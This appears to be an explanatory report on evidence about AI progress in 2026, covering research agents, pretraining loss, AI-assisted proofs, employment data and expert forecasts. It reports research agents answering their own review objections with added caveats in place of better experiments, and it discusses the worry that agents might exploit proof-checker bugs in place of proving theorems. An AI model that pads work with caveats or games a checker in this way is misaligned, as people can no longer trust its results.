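Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, avoided the problem by using unpublished research. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars in computing and model credits to answer each question and write a paper. The original researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

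The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to understand the rejections. Some of the agents' early ideas impressed the expert reviewers, but the agents dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course. The agents also ran automated reviews of their own drafts, which contained many of the objections that the experts later made. They responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of running better experiments, and they stopped with more than half of their model credits unused.

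Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kapoor and some of the other researchers are known for doubting that AI research will soon be automated, so they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and published the disagreements. One disagreement was over whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early conclusions. The answer affects how long the weakness will last, because better software for managing the agents might get them unstuck, while fixing a lack of creativity would probably require a better model.

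METR found a similar weakness in the tasks calling for judgement that it included in its November update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

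AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference came from better programmers choosing the better model. However, the experiment had no group working without AI, and its goal was easy to measure by timing the program.

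### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released data on pretraining loss suggesting that one part of AI development had sped up sharply. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, before reinforcement learning has taught it to solve problems or act as an assistant.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in a passage, where a token is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gave the right token 50% every time would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At 50% it is 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers measure the loss on text kept out of the training data, so that a model cannot get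 a low loss by memorising the text.

OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own programs. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Nine months at the new rate brought as much improvement as more than five years at the old one. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

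"Seven times faster" therefore describes the slope of pretraining loss at OpenAI. It does not mean that the company's models gained ability seven times as fast, because loss and ability can change independently. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which the loss does not measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes the same limitation when presenting Anthropic's own loss data.

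The earlier rate was also unusually low, so almost any recovery would look dramatic by comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. Part of the flatness may come from the measurement, since OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it made GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's whole shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI itself says the sample of text was small.

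Even if the acceleration is real, AI's contribution cannot be separated from other possible causes using these data, which give only each model's loss and release date. A researcher would also need to know how much compute went into each model, which new methods it used and how long people would have taken to find those methods without AI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation in which AI has no special role. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the improvements its staff had accumulated and then used computing power that was already available. The bend in the graph comes at almost the same time, which fits this explanation but does not rule out substantial help from AI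 in fixing the problems.

Evidence from Anthropic is ambiguous for similar reasons. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, draws on confidential company data, and Newsroom America describes its finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR writes that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. A blogger offers an alternative explanation in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024. OpenAI's benchmark scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason step by step, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic simply adopted large-scale training in reasoning a year later, that would explain its acceleration without any contribution from AI systems doing research.

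### Why progress is uneven

AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, partly because automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy to scale. It may take years to learn whether a new research direction is valuable, and experts disagree in the meantime.

Automatic checking also helps a finished model. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%, and a checking program can pick out the correct answer. Without such a program, the agent has to choose by its own judgement, so the extra attempts help much less. Benchmarks therefore exaggerate how well agents do at work that a program can't check, because researchers can build large benchmarks most cheaply from tasks that a computer can mark.

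Some results are easy to check but expensive to obtain. Testing an idea for a training method means training a model, so an agent with a limited budget has to choose which ideas to test. Experienced researchers are valuable largely because they make this choice well. AI should therefore contribute most where checks are reliable and cheap, such as in making existing code run faster.

Kirgis and colleagues expect rapid gains in efficiency for this reason but doubt that they will lead to explosive progress. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how the slowest part of a job limits the whole. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes

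1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up of half the work makes the project only about twice as fast, and the same speed-up of 90% of the work makes it about nine times as fast. Cheaper training could raise f by turning some questions of judgement into questions that an experiment can settle. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study regularly with newer models, to measure how quickly the part of research that still needs people is shrinking.

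## AI in mathematics and in employment records

Unlike benchmarks, whose tasks researchers chose for testing, records of real work cover problems that people already wanted to solve and jobs that employers already paid for. Mathematics provides the clearest evidence of this kind, because mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the person or program that wrote it.

As recently as 2025, AI mostly made small improvements to known mathematical results. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a trial in which mathematicians gave 67 problems to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short of it for the other eight. In 2026 AI began to settle famous open questions.

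### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because each inner point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. If he was right, the largest number of pairs would grow as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

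OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model constructed arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed as n grows. *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026), a summary of the announcement, reports that Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 is only about 1.2 for a million points and 25 for 10¹⁰⁰ points, but it eventually exceeds any factor the conjecture allowed.

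People played a small part in this result, setting the problem, verifying the proof and sharpening the exponent. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the result the first one "produced autonomously by an AI" that was exciting in itself.

### The Jacobian conjecture, worked through

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one point into another using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point, meaning that different nearby inputs give different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible. This is true with one variable, because a polynomial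 with a constant non-zero slope is a sloping straight line.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual post on X, Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts. Baez (2026) gives the formula. Writing t for xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where

P = y²(3t + 4)(t + 1) + z(t + 1)³

Q = 3xy²(3t + 4) + 3xz(t + 1)² + y

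R = 2x − x³z − 3x²y

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that no two inputs share an output. Finding every input with the output (−1/4, 0, 0) shows that some do.

If x = 0, then t = 0 and Q = y, so y = 0. Then P = z, so z = −1/4. This gives one input, (0, 0, −1/4).

If x is not 0, the condition R = 0 gives x²z = 2 − 3t. The formulas for P and Q also imply that 3xP = (t + 1)(Q − y). Putting in P = −1/4 and Q = 0 gives 3x/4 = (t + 1)y, and multiplying by x gives 3x²/4 = t(t + 1). Now multiply the equation P = −1/4 by x² and replace x²y² with t², x²z with 2 − 3t, and x² with 4t(t + 1)/3:

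t²(3t + 4)(t + 1) + (2 − 3t)(t + 1)³ = −t(t + 1)/3

Since t + 1 cannot be 0 here, both sides can be divided by it. On the left, the cubes and squares of t then cancel, which leaves

t + 2 = −t/3

The solution is t = −3/2, so x² = 1 and x is 1 or −1. The corresponding inputs are (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Three different inputs therefore have the same output, and the conjecture is false. It also fails in every higher dimension, because the same map can be extended to leave the extra coordinates unchanged. The two-dimensional case needs a separate argument.

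The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the example is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Three polynomials of this degree in three variables have 360 coefficients in total, so a blind search that tried only five values for each would face about 10²⁵¹ combinations.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) reports that Alpöge's announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, who wrote the paper, independently checked the counterexample with a proof assistant, a program that tests each logical step of a proof.

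### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given size. For primes below a trillion, it gives 37,607,950,281, which is 38,263 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a trillion can be no larger than about 1.1 million, and similar limits apply at other sizes. The formal version is about the zeta function, which encodes the primes and equals zero at certain complex numbers. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros, apart from some trivial ones, have real part 1/2.

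In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October OpenAI proved the generalised quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about a larger family of functions, and human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, made with Claude.

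Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. The forecast on the site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement and the 2040s as late as July, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Some forecasters there rarely update their numbers, so forecasters' actual expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

Mowshowitz quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes dividing the work with Claude. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. That argument depends on counting a zero more than once, and ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Alpöge was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work towards the right analogue in the real problem. Claude then suggested many of the decisive steps, including the required length of a chain of constructions,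 called theta lifts, that imitates the repeated counting. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have solved the problem alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. Claude did have that guidance, but this does not show what it would have achieved with less. Other AI results needed much less guidance. According to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

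Companies' own accounts do not always settle whether AI or people did the work. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians had already been circulating rumours about the proof's origins, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Outsiders can check such a proof in full, but they have no way to tell how much of it came from people.

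### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but some larger number systems lose this property. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be split further. Mathematicians use an object called a class group to measure how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average across many number systems.

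One prediction concerns the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields, which are number systems built from the square root of a negative number. For each odd prime p, some elements of the class group give the identity when raised to the power p. The number of these elements is always a power of p (1, p, p² and so on), and its predicted average across the fields is exactly 2. For p = 5, the average would be 2 if three-quarters of the fields had one such element and the rest had five.

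Mathematicians proved the p = 3 case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture in 1971. For p = 5, they had not even shown that the average the conjecture predicts is finite, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind published a 191-page proof that the average for p = 5 is 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, made the initial discovery and the later advances under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The cases for larger primes are still open.

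### Proofs that nobody has read

Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). No one could have refereed it in the usual way, but volunteers certified it within a day.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof was checked. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

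Using several checkers guards against faults in any one of them. During 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs in proof assistants, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports no case of an agent doing this without being asked. Breitner had nevertheless written a checker with a proof of its reliability, and the volunteers used it on the Riemann proof.

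A certificate establishes that a theorem is true without explaining why. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that these AI proofs have not. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

This objection is about the purpose of mathematics and does not weaken the results as evidence of ability. AI also seems able to help with the explaining. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of irregularity in the primes, do not exist. By early November mathematicians had found much simpler versions, several with AI's help, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the argument to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who produced another version,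 begins by asking an AI for the main ideas, then fills in the details and returns with questions when stuck.

### How far the success carries over

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". That includes much of programming and parts of engineering, and Yudkowsky particularly worries that it includes improving AI's ability to build AI.

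Most intellectual work is harder to test than the Riemann proof, which the volunteers could compare with a precise statement of the goal that experts had agreed on beforehand. Nobody can write an equally complete statement of what makes a good school policy or a fair divorce settlement. Errors can also do more harm in other fields. A wrong medical treatment can injure a patient before anyone learns that it was wrong, whereas a wrong proof wastes only computing time.

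Published successes also don't show how often the AI failed. OpenAI's 377 results would be stronger evidence of ability if it had tried 400 problems than if it had tried 40,000. The AlphaEvolve trial is more informative because it reported every problem. The failure rate matters for everyday work, but it hardly matters for a single famous theorem, where one valid proof is enough.

AI found the Jacobian map and the unit distance construction, both new results that specialists had sought for decades, so it can do more than recombine existing knowledge in trivial ways. These results are much weaker evidence about AI's ability to do work in which people disagree over what counts as success. Progress on such work could still come quickly if developers find a substitute for automatic checks, or if skills learned in mathematics improve a model's judgement more generally.

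### How mathematicians see their prospects

De Toffoli and Duede write that many mathematicians are unhappy about the results of 2026. One practical worry is that the field may no longer need people if AI can solve its important problems. Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, had spent decades trying to prove that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. He told Quanta Magazine that seeing the proof was "quite emotional".

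Worries about jobs can harm mathematics even if they turn out to be wrong, because students may leave the field over them. Some mathematicians are already reconsidering how to hire. Quanta Magazine reports that 32 who met at Harvard suggested that departments might accept research statements with no mention of future plans, because methods are changing so fast.

### What employment records show

Economists look for displacement, the loss of work to machines, by comparing employment in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Exposure is usually an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. It is high for software development and customer service and low for plumbing. If AI is replacing people, employment should weaken more in the highly exposed occupations.

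*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, analyzed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to that of people the same age in less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the exposed jobs held steady or grew.

The 13% figure is a relative gap, not a 13% loss of jobs. It would appear if employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 87 while employment elsewhere stayed at 100, or if exposed jobs stayed at 100 while others grew to about 115. In the second case, no young workers would have lost exposed jobs, but newcomers would have missed out on growth.

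The main rival explanation is that other economic changes coincided with the arrival of AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when American interest rates were rising sharply and technology companies had just hired heavily during the pandemic. Higher rates make investment more expensive, and a company that has hired too many people stops recruiting. Both would hurt young programmers, whose work is also highly exposed to AI.

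The three economists addressed this by comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same firm at the same time. If high interest rates make a firm cut all its hiring by a tenth, the cut affects both groups equally and drops out of the comparison. The 13% gap excludes such firm-wide changes. A gap also persisted when they left out technology firms, so earlier over-hiring in that industry cannot be the whole explanation. The method cannot remove the effect of a shock that makes firms cut exposed jobs in particular. For example, a bank short of money might cancel its software projects but keep its branch staff, which would create a gap that AI had not caused.

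### From doing the task to replacing the worker

An employer does not automatically cut staff when AI can do their tasks. Suppose AI halves the hours of human work needed for each report that a consultancy sells. If lower prices bring in 60% more orders, the firm needs 20% fewer hours than before (0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8). If orders double, it needs the same number of hours as before. The same technical ability can therefore reduce employment in one occupation and leave it unchanged in another, depending on how much more customers buy.

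Most jobs also combine several kinds of work. A mathematics professor teaches, supervises students and reviews papers as well as proving theorems. AI's ability to prove theorems may change what a department looks for when hiring without removing the need for a lecturer. Junior jobs are more vulnerable because they often have a larger share of well-defined tasks that someone else checks, and because not hiring is cheaper and less disruptive than dismissing staff. Employers who stop hiring juniors may run short of experienced people years later, unless AI can do the senior work by then.

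Employment records also lag behind the technology. A company with 1,000 employees that normally hires 100 people a year to replace those who leave will shrink by only 2% if it hires 80 instead, and companies may take years to reorganise around a new tool. A study published in 2025 cannot include the effects of the models that settled famous conjectures in 2026, so its finding that older workers kept their jobs is weak evidence that they will continue to keep them.

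## What surveys of researchers and forecasts say

Tests and employment records show what AI has already done. Forecasts of when it might do more usually come from asking people, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which first ran it in 2016. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group contacted people who had published at leading machine learning venues in 2022 and offered them $50 each for responding. It received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results in a journal in 2025, two years after the survey, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

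The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of those who got this question named the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half estimated the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a smaller survey of 738 researchers a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

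Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The year 2047 therefore comes from the combined curve, and few respondents may have had it in mind.

### How wording moved the date by 69 years

AI Impacts asked other respondents about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast put the chance of this at 50% by 2116, 69 years later than the equivalent date for all tasks.

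The survey's two answers, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That is less likely to explain the gap, because the question asked only whether machines "could be built". The word "occupation" probably made people picture everything a nurse or judge does, while "task" made them picture something a program might already be able to do. The survey doesn't show which picture gives the better forecast, so it makes sense to quote both dates.

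Questions about risk had a similar problem. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Other respondents were asked how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely.

Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, but it fell to 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

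### Who answers

The response rate was 15%, so the people who replied may differ from those who did not. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told *Scientific American*, in "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", that many were written from the perspective of people worried about extinction, and that some required him to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist.

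AI Impacts checked for some kinds of bias. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, but their views on extreme risk were similar. Among them, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents and 48% of people with 20 or more years in their field. These results make it unlikely that a lack of senior researchers skewed the survey, but the checks do not measure how many people refused for Dietterich's reasons, because nobody knows the opinions of those who did not take part.

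Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most about AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". This is compatible with the results of surveys that ask for the probability of extinction, since a person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is happening now. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, which may not be extinction unless the survey raises it.

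### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single survey about distant dates is almost impossible to score. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to solve this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asking the same people new questions every month, many about the next year or two. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. The institute compares their forecasts with those of members of the public and superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments.

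Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. These were the median forecasts for METR's time horizon and the groups' views on AI's effects:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
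| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The first row was soon out of date. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already more than the public expected by the end of the year and close to what the other two groups expected.

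AI may soon reach the forecast in the second row, where the median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030. By November METR had reportedly measured horizons of about a working week. If that is a 50% figure, and the 50% horizon is still about five and a half times the 80% one, as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is now about seven hours.

To meet the panel's demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, expected it in 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore nearer 40% (half of 80%) than 50%, although medians from separate questions do not multiply exactly. Superforecasters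 also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked both groups to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

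### The disputed scenario question

In the panel's first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panel members would then choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but later had to change how it reported the question.

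Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including a blogger called titotal, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is sure that a candidate will get 55% of the vote thinks the candidate is almost certain to win. Similarly, a panel member who was confident of moderate progress might still have expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute accepted the objection and corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say progress most closely matches the rapid scenario.

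The critics also thought the slow scenario described fast progress. In it, AI could handle about half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and home robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. People who expected less could only choose "slow". One of the panel's researchers replied that "best matching" covered anything slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That is a reasonable reading of the option, but calling so much progress "slow" may still have pushed people's answers towards faster progress. The software part of the scenario, at least, looks modest by the standards of late 2026.

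### How the AI Futures Project builds its forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, uses models instead of polls. It is known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

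The group's model estimates how much effective compute developers need to build an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it. The first version used METR's time horizons to set this amount. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call that method seriously flawed because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

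In August 2026 they added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the one they prefer. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The group estimates how quickly uplift minus one doubles, then extends the trend to the level an automated coder would provide. For example, if AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, uplift minus one is 0.5. Three doublings would bring it to 4, making programmers five times as fast as they would be without AI.

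AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier through 2026. In the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much bigger change in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

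The main reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is consistent with multiplying the effects of the different causes (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

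They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
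| Run the full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods use the same few measurements. METR would not have been surprised if the overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. By the same conversion, AI's contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold, even if the 80% guess is right. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the estimate properly.

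The February date is the least reliable because it comes from the small minority of simulations that matched the new figure, in a model that had just failed to predict it. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later. They say that they published quickly because of the urgency, that the modelling may contain errors, and that they could not reach strong conclusions about why the old model went wrong.

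Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026) that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In the spring, Sarma and colleagues had found that the dates from surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute had all moved earlier, and they considered this consistency a stronger signal than any one method. However, the forecasters follow the same news and read each other's work, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

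### Which predictions came true

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) is the most detailed recent scoring of forecasts. He compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what happened. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions, mostly by prominent people in AI. The table combines examples from both.

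| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on the LiveCodeBench Pro programming benchmark by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
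| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Correct |
| AI writes 90% of code by the end of 2025 (Dario Amodei) | Missed; more than 80% at Anthropic by June 2026 |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk) | Missed |
| Radiologists are obsolete by 2021 (Geoffrey Hinton) | Missed |

The biggest error was about mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and their median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list until about 2054. The LEAP experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November volunteers certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had made with Claude.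 Both are Millennium Prize problems.

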